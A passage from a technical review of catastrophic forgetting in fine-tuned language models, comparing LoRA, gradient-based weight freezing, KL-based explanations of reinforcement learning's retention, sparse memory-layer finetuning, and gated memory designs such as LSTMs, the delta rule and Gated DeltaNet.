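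The test has several weaknesses. Yang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, where Thinking Machines found it least effective. Yang and colleagues also don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs. The learning score counts questions the model had trained on, so it may reflect memorised answers. The model also learned only about a quarter of the MMLU questions it had got wrong.

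The choice of optimiser probably matters more than any of this. The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning used plain gradient descent. When Yang and colleagues switched to Adam for full fine-tuning, the model learned 647 of the 678 MMLU questions, almost four times as many as before, and forgot 203 instead of 188. The comparison was therefore far from the best trade-off between learning and forgetting that full fine-tuning can reach, and LoRA might do better or worse than full fine-tuning closer to it.

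Even so, the result is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' findings for mathematics, where LoRA forgot no less than full fine-tuning when both had learned the same amount. Their code results are the main evidence that LoRA can forget less without learning less. LoRA seems to forget less partly because it learns less, and any further benefit depends on the data.

### Which weights to freeze

The main subject of Yang and colleagues' paper is a different restriction, which freezes far fewer weights. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method compares the gradients for old and new examples as a whole. Collaborative parameter learning compares them one weight at a time:

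$$s_j = \frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \theta_j} \cdot \frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

If $s_j$ is negative, a change to weight $j$ that helps with the new questions would raise the error on the old ones, so the method freezes that weight. It updates all other weights as usual.

In the toy network, the first small step on task B lowers both weights and slightly worsens the output on A. From then on, a gradient step on A would raise $w_1$ and one on B would lower it, so the method freezes $w_1$. A doesn't depend on $w_2$, so $w_2$ can keep changing until the network has learned B. The weights end very close to (1, −1), the setting that solves both tasks.

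In the language models, the rule typically froze 50% to 75% of the weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 of the MMLU questions, as many as with full fine-tuning, and forgot none. On ARC-Challenge it learned 163, compared with 104 with full fine-tuning, and again forgot none. On the same MMLU questions, EWC learned 164 and forgot 178. A faster version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method forgot only 4 but learned 129.

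The zeros depend on the method having access to every old question used to test forgetting, which is unusually favourable. When Yang and colleagues tested it on old MMLU questions that it had not used, it forgot 10.9% of them, compared with 26.0% for full fine-tuning and 14.4% for replay. It also learned more new questions than replay, 179 against 157. But like replay, it needs old examples, and it has to compute gradients on them.

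LoRA led to about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, although it trained less than 1% as many weights. Collaborative parameter learning led to much less forgetting, although it left at least a quarter of the weights free to change. The number of weights that can change is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will forget.

An engineer can also protect important directions when training with LoRA. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, describe LaLoRA, which applies an EWC-style penalty to the added weights alone. Before training, they estimate the importance of each entry of $A$ and $B$ from a few batches of ordinary text tasks. The penalty then discourages moving each entry away from its starting value, in proportion to its importance. At those starting values, the added weights have no effect.

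The experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics at rank 16 and compared LaLoRA with a penalty that treats all added weights equally. The comparison uses two settings of each penalty, one that favoured new learning and one that favoured old abilities. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | Old abilities (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | 60.9 | 24.8 |
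| Equal penalty, favouring new learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, favouring new learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Equal penalty, favouring old abilities | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, favouring old abilities | 64.9 | 24.0 |

When the settings favoured new learning, the importance estimates made almost no difference. The equal penalty and LaLoRA both kept more of the old abilities without a measurable loss in mathematics. When the settings favoured old abilities, the equal penalty reduced the mathematics score by 6.4 points and LaLoRA reduced it by only 0.8, although LaLoRA retained slightly less of the old abilities. As in the EWC examples, importance estimates are most useful when the restriction is strong.

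Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance from the same three collections that they used to measure old abilities, which favours their method. They checked this by estimating importance from one collection at a time. Two of the three were each enough on their own to reduce forgetting on all three, so the estimate carries over to some extent to collections it was not based on.

The best rank may also vary from task to task. Liao, He and colleagues argue in *Spectral Disentanglement* that when a model learns tasks in sequence, giving each the same rank mixes shared knowledge with knowledge specific to one task. They say this makes the model forget earlier tasks and leaves too little room for complex new ones. According to *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation*, learning within a single set of added weights is often concentrated in a few directions, which makes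 interference with old knowledge more likely. The paper's method spreads the learning more evenly and avoids directions that were important for earlier tasks. This improved retention and transfer to later tasks on several benchmarks with images and text.

### Limiting how far the outputs move

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how much the model's answers to the new task change, whichever weights produce the change. They measure this with the *KL divergence* between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

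$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the first two are correct. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One trained model gives 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, and another gives 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 0.14 for the first and 2.33 for the second. The second has unlearned a correct answer that it used to prefer, which the task didn't require.

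The training method affects which of these models results. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. If those are always the second answer, it ends up like the second model. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Shenfeld and colleagues study, the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. If training discards the wrong answers and reinforces the rest, the two correct answers keep their two-to-one ratio, as in the first model.

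Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and retention of old abilities. With reinforcement learning, old abilities stayed nearly constant as performance on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning also improved performance on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

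To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a much smaller network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The total change in the weights explained 34%, and weighting each change by its importance to the old task, as EWC does, raised this to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

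These are correlations, but two further tests support the idea. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. The target answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

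In these experiments, reinforcement learning forgot little because it learned from answers that the model was already likely to give, not because it changed fewer weights. An earlier study had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding in a low-precision number format. With a more precise format, the models performed identically and the changes were no longer sparse. The changes also had full rank, so the low forgetting didn't depend on limiting either the rank of the changes or the number of weights changed.

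A model that learns only from its own answers has trouble learning answers it rarely gives. If it gives the correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 32 attempts is about 0.3%, and without a correct answer there is nothing to reward. For example, supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a new employee's phone number from an example, but reinforcement learning could teach it only if the model happened to guess the number. The experiments in *RL's Razor* used tasks on which reinforcement learning could match the performance of supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure this limitation.

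Song Lai and colleagues also reported that year that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they explained it differently. They credited the way reinforcement learning uses wrong answers, by making the model less likely to give them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry questions. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained about as much as the standard one, while a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. These results favour Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, but they come from only one task.

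Shenfeld and colleagues' theory is less complete than their experiments. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that reinforcement learning finds the correct solution closest to the original model, but the proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the original. That version predicted forgetting slightly less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. They also say they can't yet explain why changing answers to the new task should damage old abilities, and don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

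A single divergence for the new task also can't identify which old knowledge is at risk, but Yang and colleagues' gradients can to some extent. Among the MMLU questions whose gradients opposed the new training, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 48.9% of the most strongly opposed third and 1.4% of the least opposed third. Computing these gradients requires the old questions, whereas computing the divergence requires only the new task and a copy of the original model.

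## Sparse memory finetuning: updating only a few memory slots

The model uses LoRA's added weights to process every input, so training on one fact can change the answer to an unrelated question. Storing different pieces of knowledge in different weights, and using only a few of those weights at a time, would reduce this interference. Sparse memory finetuning uses a large table of such weights inside the model and updates only a few of its rows at each training step.

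### How a memory layer works

Engineers call this table a *memory layer* and its rows *slots*. Each slot has a *key*, which determines when the model reads it, and a *value*, which is what it adds to the computation. Both are lists of numbers set in training. For each token, the layer computes a query $q$, compares it with the keys $a_i$, and reads only the $k$ slots that match best. Its output is a weighted average of their values $v_i$:

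$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} s_i v_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{a_i \cdot q}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} e^{a_j \cdot q}}.$$

If $k$ is 2 and the two best matches score 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Every other slot has a weight of zero, so changing its value can't affect the output for this token.

Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) describes a faster method that builds every key from two halves, each taken from a separate short list. Two lists of 1,000 halves each give a million combinations, and the layer can find the best matches for a query by searching just the two lists.

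Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, trained language models with memory layers in place of some feed-forward layers from the start. The gains were largest on factual questions. A model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters and 64 million slots came close to the performance of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ten times as much computation. But performance fell when they replaced more than three feed-forward layers, so memory layers seem to complement feed-forward layers but not fully replace them.

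### Choosing which slots to change

A single token reads few slots, but a training batch (the group of examples used for one update) can read hundreds of thousands. Some of these slots help with grammar or other things that nearly every text needs. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, try to leave those slots alone and change only the ones specific to the new material.

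Before training, they run the model on 1,000 batches of general pretraining text and record which slots each batch reads. Then, for every new batch, they count how often it reads each slot and compute a score called TF-IDF. Search engines use this score to find the words that distinguish one document from others. For slot $i$ it is

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n(i) + 1},$$

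where $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n(i)$ is how many of those read the slot at least once. Training then changes the values of the $t$ slots with the highest scores. The other slots, all the keys and the rest of the model stay frozen for that step, though the model still reads them.

Suppose a batch makes 500,000 reads and reads each of two slots 1,000 times. The first factor is 0.002 for both. If 900 of the 1,000 background batches also read the first slot, the logarithm is log(1001/901) ≈ 0.105 and the slot's score is about 0.0002. If only 9 of them read the second slot, the logarithm is log(1001/10) ≈ 4.6 and the score is about 0.0092. The second slot therefore scores about 44 times as high as the first, although the batch read both equally often. A slot that every background batch reads scores zero.

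The method uses frequency of use as a proxy for importance, as EWC uses the Fisher estimate. Each restriction lasts for only one batch. The method then chooses a new list of permitted slots, so 1,000 batches with $t = 500$ could change up to 500,000 slots in total. However, it gives special protection only to what the model learned in pretraining, because the background counts never change. A slot that stores a newly learned fact still counts as rarely used, so a later batch may overwrite it.

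### Learning a thousand facts

Lin and colleagues replaced the feed-forward part of one middle layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of one million slots. They rephrased 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA as statements. The model then learned these facts one after another, with each batch made up of paraphrases of a single fact. They set $t$ to 500. The comparison models had no memory layer but were pretrained on the same data.

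They measured forgetting by the drop in F1 score on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. With the same level of new learning, the score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates.

These percentages are measured from low starting scores. The ordinary model's F1 on NaturalQuestions was 0.14 at learning rates too small to teach it anything, so an 89% fall would take it to about 0.015. The memory model also started higher, which Lin and colleagues attribute to better retention of knowledge during pretraining. The comparison therefore involves two different models as well as different rules for updating them.

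In a second test, the model read 1,824 chunks of Wikipedia documents, each in several synthetic rewordings, and then answered 100 questions about them. Each batch now contained more information, so Lin and colleagues raised $t$ to 10,000. All three methods reached the same score on the questions, but sparse updates again caused much less forgetting. Full fine-tuning and LoRA learned far better than they had from single facts, probably because the training text was more varied.

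Variety in the training examples matters in other experiments too. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts one at a time into Qwen3-4B with LoRA. When they trained each fact as a repeated statement, the model ended with 1% accuracy on the earlier facts, compared with 46% when they used 24 varied examples per fact. How they trained the later facts made a difference of 37.6 percentage points, while how they trained the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. The experiment tested forgetting of recent facts, which Lin and colleagues' NaturalQuestions score doesn't measure, but it is a reason not to treat a 71% loss as typical of LoRA.

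### Separating the restriction from the architecture

Lin and colleagues also measured the tradeoff between learning and forgetting by plotting each run's score on the new trivia facts against its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For full fine-tuning, they varied the learning rate. For LoRA, they varied the rank, the scaling, the learning rate and the choice of matrices. For sparse updates, they tried two learning rates and values of $t$ from 25 to 1,000. Runs that learned more generally forgot more, but sparse updates gave the best combinations of learning and retention.

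The frontier for full fine-tuning appears to have only two points. Lin and colleagues tried four learning rates but left out runs in which learning failed, and they say it failed at every rate above 0.000005.

Tests within the memory model are more informative about the restriction, because the architecture and the starting point stay the same. The model learned about as much when training could change only the top 500 slots as when it could change every slot that a batch read, so the tighter limit caused almost no intransigence. It also reduced forgetting. The model forgot much more when training could change all of its weights, so a memory layer alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

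Ranking slots by raw counts, without the background term, gave similar learning at $t = 500$ but more forgetting. At $t = 50$, it was clearly worse for both learning and forgetting, probably because general-purpose slots take up much of a short list ranked by raw counts and leave few places for the fact itself. Forgetting also increased when the researchers used the trivia questions as the background text, because the ranking no longer identified the slots that other kinds of text rely on.

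A limit of 500 slots reduces learning very little because few slots are relevant to any one fact. Training on a fact can help the model answer a later question only if it changes a slot that the model also reads when answering. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that a question and all the paraphrases of its fact had in common, and typically found 100 to 500. Often the model could learn the fact by updating even fewer. The question about the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* had 169 shared slots, and the model learned the answer with a limit of $t = 25$. The question about the first American-born winner of golf's British Open had 193, and the model needed $t = 100$.

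The main complication is that the reported results use different optimisers, with plain gradient descent (SGD) for sparse updates and AdamW (Adam with weight decay) for full fine-tuning and LoRA. AdamW suits sparse updates badly because its momentum can keep moving a slot after it drops off the list, and its weight decay can shrink slots that were never on the list. Lin and colleagues say that sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used AdamW, and that switching them to SGD reduced forgetting further.

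Using SGD also changed the results for the other methods. In LoRA's best run with SGD, F1 on the new facts reached 0.58 and the NaturalQuestions score fell from about 0.14 to 0.09. This loss of roughly 36% was half of what LoRA lost with AdamW. Full fine-tuning reached 0.65 on the new facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01. Sparse updates still had the advantage, exceeding 0.7 on the new facts. However, part of LoRA's 71% loss came from AdamW, which also made it learn more.

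### Adding memory to a finished model

Most language models have no memory layer, so using this method means adding one. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added three memory layers of 16,384 slots each to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. They trained these layers on 50,000 general assistant responses. Then they trained the model on 60,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA, allowing each training step to change the values of at most 512 slots per layer.

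They compared TF-IDF with a rule based on KL divergence that ranks each slot by $p \log(p/p_{\text{background}})$, where $p$ is the slot's share of all reads. TF-IDF counts a slot once per background batch, however often the batch reads it, while the KL rule counts every read. The results below are averages over several runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

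| Method | MedMCQA (%) | Perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| Added memory, KL | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Added memory with trainable scale, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| Added memory with trainable scale, KL | 37.8 | 13.1 | 22.3 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

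With the KL rule, sparse updates gained 2.5 points on the exam and lost 0.4 points on TriviaQA. LoRA gained 4.6 points and lost about 6, and full fine-tuning gained 5.4 and lost about 9. The sparse updates thus learned roughly half as much as the other methods. With Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule, in the simplest version, the model learned almost nothing. The differences between the sparse versions are small for a test of 1,000 questions. The random choice of questions alone gives each score an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, though using the same questions for every method reduces the effect on comparisons.

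Part of the lost learning came from freezing the scale of each memory layer's output, rather than from limiting the number of slots. The model multiplies that output by a single number before adding it to the rest of the computation, and in the first two memory rows of the table this number stayed frozen during the medical training. When Gupta and colleagues let the three numbers change, one per memory layer, the gain rose from 0.2 points to 2.5 with TF-IDF and from 2.5 to 3.4 with the KL rule. With the KL rule, the loss on TriviaQA also grew from 0.4 points to 3.3, so some of the earlier stability came from learning less.

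Gupta and colleagues ran LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one setting each, so their result doesn't show which method has the better frontier. They also acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the extra training on assistant responses. Running a comparison that updated every slot of the added memory would have helped isolate the effect of sparse updates, as it did for Lin and colleagues.

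A month earlier, the same four researchers had reported a more favourable result in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026). They replaced three feed-forward layers in the same Qwen model with new memory layers, trained these until the model recovered its general abilities, and then taught it facts from TriviaQA or SimpleQA. The model learned quickly and forgot little with sparse updates, whereas with full fine-tuning it learned little and got worse at school mathematics. TF-IDF preserved performance on NaturalQuestions better when the new facts came from TriviaQA, while the KL rule gave more stable results on SimpleQA.

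This is weak support. Full fine-tuning learned the most in the later paper, so its poor result in the earlier one may reflect too little training or an unsuitable learning rate. The earlier paper has no LoRA comparison, reports its results only as curves, and names HellaSwag as the target task in one place and TriviaQA in another. In the later paper, replacing feed-forward layers raised perplexity by about 26% and improved the medical exam score by only about one point.

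### Why sparse updates learned less in the later studies

Lin and colleagues' model had used its memory throughout pretraining, so the rest of the network had learned to store and look up knowledge there. The Qwen model had only a short period of extra training to do the same, and the effect of the three scaling numbers suggests that the connection between its network and its memory was weak. But having a memory since pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will learn well.

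Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion ordinary parameters and a pretrained table of 320 million rows. The table is an *n-gram memory*, in which the last two or three tokens determine which rows the model reads, with no learned keys. Wu trained the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 examples per language. One method updated only the rows that the model read for the training examples. The other two used LoRA, either training the same added weights throughout or adding new weights for each language and merging them into the model. The totals below are sums of Wu's counts for the seven languages.

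| What training changed | Correct just after each language (of 448) | Correct at the end (of 448) | Mathematics problems solved at the end (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory rows | 283 | 255 | 68 |
| One set of LoRA weights | 340 | 295 | 32 |
| New LoRA weights per language | 336 | 309 | 94 |

The original model solved 71 of the mathematics problems, so memory updates left that ability almost unchanged. The large swings with LoRA partly reflect whether the model wrote its final answer in a form that the checker could read. Memory updates were clearly worse for new learning, trailing by about 12 percentage points just after training on each language. They also led to forgetting, with accuracy on the first six languages falling by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the single set of LoRA weights and 7.0 for new weights per language.

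Wu attributes this to later languages rewriting rows that earlier ones also used, including rows for the chat format that every example shares. Wu didn't use TF-IDF, which would give such common rows low scores. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026), which writes to the same table while the model runs, suggests that these rows can have a large effect. Eight formatting rows caused over 98% of the change to mathematics inputs at the layer where the model reads the table. But resetting those rows also removed an improvement in predicting mathematical text, so leaving common slots unchanged may sometimes lose a benefit.

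Wu also added an empty table to Llama-3-8B, which had no built-in memory. Updating this table disturbed Llama's processing of general text even less than updating the pretrained table had disturbed Qwen's, but the stored languages again interfered with one another. Both built-in and added memories therefore protected the original model but did not reliably protect new tasks from one another.

What the model is taught may matter more than the memory's origin. Lin and colleagues tested the model on the same facts they had taught it, while MedMCQA and the inflection tasks test new questions and new words, so the model has to generalize. A fact about a particular cat can be stored in a few slots that the model rarely reads for other texts, but a skill that applies to many inputs may require changes to widely used slots, which TF-IDF selection avoids.

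*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that facts suit this kind of memory. The researchers changed facts in a language model by editing only its n-gram memory, with stronger penalties on entries that many inputs use. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately altered facts, the edits succeeded on 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of new paraphrases. The score for leaving related but unedited facts alone fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. Ordinary gradient training of the same memory succeeded on 99.0% of the original prompts but only 59.1% of the paraphrases. The model reads different entries for different wordings, and the paper's method covers several wordings at once.

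The distinction between facts and skills isn't sharp, though. In Wu's experiment, memory updates taught the model some inflection rules. On Armenian, they led to 61 correct answers out of 64, against 63 and 64 for the two uses of LoRA. They fell far behind mainly on the hardest languages, with 13 against 32 and 31 on Northern Sami, and 6 against 23 for both uses of LoRA on Navajo. Wu used the same peak learning rate for all three methods, which may have hurt the results of memory updates, since the best rate differs a lot between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

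The size of the memory is another possible cause. In Lin and colleagues' trivia experiment, a batch averaged about half a read per slot. In the small Qwen model, a batch of 16 questions with 100 tokens each would average about six reads per slot in every memory layer. The 512 slots that could change were 3% of a layer, compared with 0.05% in the larger memory. When so many tokens share the same slots, few slots can be specific to one piece of knowledge. A shortage of writable weights is a less likely cause, since the added memory had about 44 million trainable values over the whole run and LoRA learned more with 9 million.

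Pretraining, task, size and optimiser all changed between these studies, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Larger models with built-in memory now make a cleaner test possible. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram design, including a pretrained model with 39.5 billion parameters, 18.5 billion of them in its lookup memory. A researcher could teach one such model both isolated facts and a skill, and compare updating only the top $t$ slots with updating every slot a batch reads, tuning each method separately.

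## Gates that decide what a network writes as it reads

Sparse memory finetuning ranks memory slots with a fixed formula and changes the slots only during training. Other networks learn a rule for writing to memory and apply it as they read. For each item in the text, the network computes one or more gates, usually numbers between 0 and 1, that set how much of the item enters memory and how much old content stays. Because the network learns this rule in training, how much the gates reduce its capacity to learn depends partly on the training objective.

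An early example is the *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. In earlier networks of this kind, the same weights had to let important items in and keep the rest out, so irrelevant input kept disturbing what the network had stored. The LSTM has a separate *input gate*, $i_t$, for this job:

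$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of a cell and $g_t$ is the proposed addition. If a cell holds 5 and the gate stays closed, the cell still holds 5 after a thousand irrelevant words. Restricting writes therefore lets training connect a late error with the early input that caused it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that LSTMs could learn links across gaps of more than 1,000 steps, which earlier networks had failed to learn.

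The first LSTM had no way to empty a cell. That did little harm if an engineer reset the cells between short sequences. In a continuous stream, though, the contents could keep growing until the cell's output reached its limit and stopped responding to new input. In 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a *forget gate*, $f_t$:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t.$$

When the forget gate $f_t$ is 0, the cell loses its old content, and when it is 1, the cell works as it did without the gate. The input gate restricts writing, but the forget gate adds a second kind of write, which erases old content to make room for new content. Continual backpropagation does something similar when it replaces old units.

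### The delta rule

An LSTM cell holds one number. A matrix of fast weights, $S$, can hold many pairs of keys and values, and the network looks up a value by multiplying $S$ by its key. The simplest way to store a pair is to add the product of value and key to the matrix. The *delta rule* first checks what the memory already returns for that key and then corrects it:

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - S \cdot k)\,k.$$

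The bracketed term is the gap between the new value $v$ and the current answer $S \cdot k$. If keys have length 1, the write gate $\beta$ sets how much of that gap the network closes.

Suppose each value is a single number, so $S$ is a row of two numbers. The network stores 5 under the key (1, 0), which gives $S = (5, 0)$. It then has to store 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8), where the memory currently returns 3.

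| Second write | $S$ afterwards | New item (should be 1) | Old item (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | (5.6, 0.8) | 4 | 5.6 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | (3.8, −1.6) | 1 | 3.8 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 0.5$ | (4.4, −0.8) | 2 | 4.4 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 0$ | (5, 0) | 3 | 5 |

A uniform gate, which uses the same $\beta$ for every item, can reduce forgetting only by learning less of each new item. Writing the new item changes the old one by $\beta$ times the gap times the overlap between their keys (0.6 here). The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on the squared error, so the two items interfere in the same way as the gradients of two tasks.

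Better-separated keys ease the trade-off. If the second key is (0, 1), at right angles to the first, a full write gives $S = (5, 1)$ and both items are recalled correctly. If the second key is about (0.1, 0.995), a full write changes the old item only from 5 to 5.05. A learned gate can also help by varying $\beta$, for example by setting it high for a name and near zero for filler.

The memory can store both items exactly even though their keys in the table overlap, because $S = (5, -2.5)$ returns 5 and 1. A single write doesn't reach that setting, but replay gets closer. Writing the old item again at $\beta = 1$, and then the new one, leaves the new item at 1 and raises the old one from 3.8 to about 4.57. This stops working once there are too many items. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) explains that the length of the keys limits how many pairs the memory can keep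 fully separate, and that a long enough text will exceed that limit.

Keeping $\beta$ below 1 also limits what a network can track. If $v$ is 0, a full write erases a stored 5, but a write with $\beta = 2$ turns it into −5. A network can use these sign flips to track whether something has happened an odd or even number of times. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh cite work in which letting $\beta$ go up to 2 made such tracking possible.

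### Clearing the whole memory at once

The delta rule replaces the value under one key at a time, so it is slow to clear a memory when the text changes subject. *Gated DeltaNet*, the design in *Gated Delta Networks*, adds a second gate, $\alpha$, which shrinks everything in the memory before each write:

$$S \leftarrow \alpha S + \beta\,(v - \alpha S \cdot k)\,k.$$

The network clears the memory almost immediately when $\alpha$ is near 0, and the formula approaches the ordinary delta rule as $\alpha$ nears 1. Both gates depend only on the current input, unlike an LSTM's gates, which also depend on its previous output. This lets computers process many positions in a text at once during training.

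Two older designs show what each part contributes. DeltaNet has the delta rule but no decay, while Mamba2 has decay but simply adds new values. The researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of all three on the same data, hid one key and its value in a long text, and asked for the value. These are the percentages of correct answers at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Passkey in repeated filler | Number in real essays | Long random code in real essays |
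|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (no decay) | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba2 (no delta rule) | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

Repeated filler around a passkey contains almost nothing worth storing, so decay can only do harm. At 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved the passkey 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 30.4% for Mamba2. Real essays contain many details that might matter later, and without decay they accumulate in memory until DeltaNet can no longer retrieve them separately. The forget gate therefore reduces retention somewhat in repetitive text but improves it greatly when there is a lot to forget.

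On ordinary text, Gated DeltaNet had a perplexity of 16.42, against 17.71 for DeltaNet, and it averaged 55.3% against 52.1% on common-sense tests. In an ablation with 400 million parameters, replacing the gated rule with a "naive" delta rule, presumably one without the decay gate, raised average perplexity from 27.35 to 30.87. None of these comparisons fixes the write gate $\beta$ at 1, so they measure the value of decay and of the delta rule, but not how much the write gate helps or hurts.

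The size of the memory also restricts what a network can learn, and these gates don't fully make up for it. On questions about real documents, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, while a standard Transformer, whose *attention* mechanism keeps a record of every token it reads, scored 37.0%. The best combination of the two scored 40.1%.

### Writing what surprises the network

*Titans* (2025), a paper from researchers at Google, replaces the matrix with a small neural network, $M$, whose weights change as the model reads. Its error on each item is $\ell = \lVert M(k) - v \rVert^2$, and the gradient of that error serves as a measure of surprise. If the memory already returns the right value, the gradient is zero and the item causes no new write. The full rule is

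$$U \leftarrow \eta\,U - \theta\,\nabla \ell, \qquad M \leftarrow \alpha M + U.$$

Here $\alpha$ is again the fraction of the memory that survives, and $\theta$ sets the strength of the new write. The gate $\eta$ carries part of each update into the next step. All three depend on the input. If $M$ is a plain matrix and there is no decay or carry-over, the update becomes the delta rule with $\beta = 2\theta$.

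The carry-over is supposed to help with important text that follows a surprising event but isn't very surprising itself. In the formula, though, it only repeats part of the earlier update, and the new text still enters the memory only through its own gradient. It is therefore unclear from the formula alone how well the carry-over does this.

The *Titans* experiments compare the design with TTT, another memory that learns by gradient steps while reading but has neither the decay nor the carry-over. In two tests on 16,000-token texts, the Titans memory module found the hidden item 80.2% and 80.6% of the time. TTT scored 4.4% and 0%, and DeltaNet 5.4% and 0%. This fits the idea that controlled forgetting is important in long texts, but because TTT lacks both mechanisms, the comparison with it can't show how much the decay gate contributed.

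Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own small version of Titans because Google had released no code. Adding its memory module to a model that predicted the next film a user would watch raised the ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but this only roughly matched an ordinary model's 0.45. In a second experiment, they froze the rest of a language model and let only the memory module keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further passes it slowly fell.

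They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. If so, freezing one part of a system can stop another part from learning, even when all of that other part's weights are free to change. The evidence is thin, since the model guessed only about 5.5% of missing words correctly to begin with. The test also measured general skill at filling in missing words, while this kind of memory is meant to hold what the current text contains.

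*Nested Learning* (2025), a later paper by some of the researchers behind *Titans*, proposes a more general view. It treats a model and its training procedure as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own information to learn from and its own updates. It counts optimisers as learning modules too. On this view, a designer chooses how often each part changes, and freezing a part is the extreme case of never updating it.

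### Writing during the thinking loop

*Memoir* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) examines how often a fast memory should change. Its design has four stores: a fast one, a slower one for episodes, ordinary trainable weights and frozen weights. Before answering, the model passes its internal state through the same block several times, a process often called latent thinking. The experiment compared a version that rewrites its fast memory during every pass with one that only reads it during the passes and writes afterwards.

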